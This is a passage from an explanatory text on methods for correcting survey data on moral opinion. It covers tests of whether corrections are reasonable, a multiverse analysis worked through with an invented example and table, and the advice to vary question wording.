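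The veil-of-ignorance exercise also comes close to failing, because anyone who follows the instructions and wants to live will favor saving the larger group. Marshall's prediction about the death penalty fails if it disregards retributivists. Supplying facts usually passes the test. Sobel notes that full information would be a poor way to rig the answer, because it is hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

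Designers sometimes intend a correction to fail this test. For example, a company may legitimately decide that its chatbot will never help anyone plan a murder, whatever a survey finds, but that rule comes from the company rather than the survey.

**Does the conclusion hold under other reasonable corrections?** Four yes-or-no choices about how to correct a dataset produce 16 versions of it, and a researcher can analyze them all in what statisticians call a *multiverse analysis*. In an invented example, 54 percent of the raw answers support a policy. Dropping people who fail attention checks raises support by 1 point, dropping very fast answers lowers it by 2, weighting the sample to match the population lowers it by 1, and estimating informed opinion lowers it by 6. If the effects simply add up, support ranges from 51 to 55 percent in the eight versions without the informed-opinion estimate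 and from 45 to 49 percent in the eight with it.

| Versions | Range of support |
|---|---|
| 8 without the estimate of informed opinion | 51% to 55% |
| 8 with the estimate of informed opinion | 45% to 49% |

Only one of the four choices changes which side has the majority, and it always does. The majority therefore depends on whether people know certain facts. Reporting that the policy has a majority in half of the versions would be misleading, because that count doesn't show which choice matters. The next step is to check the facts and how well the model estimates their effect.

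Some choices, such as the weights in the model of reflective equilibrium, are matters of degree, and no researcher can try every value. Beisbart and colleagues proved that if several sets of weights all lead to the same best-scoring results, so does every mixture of those weights. A researcher can therefore test a few extreme combinations and, if they all give the same best-scoring results, skip the ones in between.

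Someone still has to decide which filters are reasonable, and all 16 versions can share the same mistake. If they all come from a survey that forced people to choose between saving a man and saving a woman, they may all indicate that the public prefers to save women, although nearly everyone would have chosen equal treatment if it had been offered. Researchers should therefore vary at least one choice they made before anybody answered, such as the wording of the question or the list of options.
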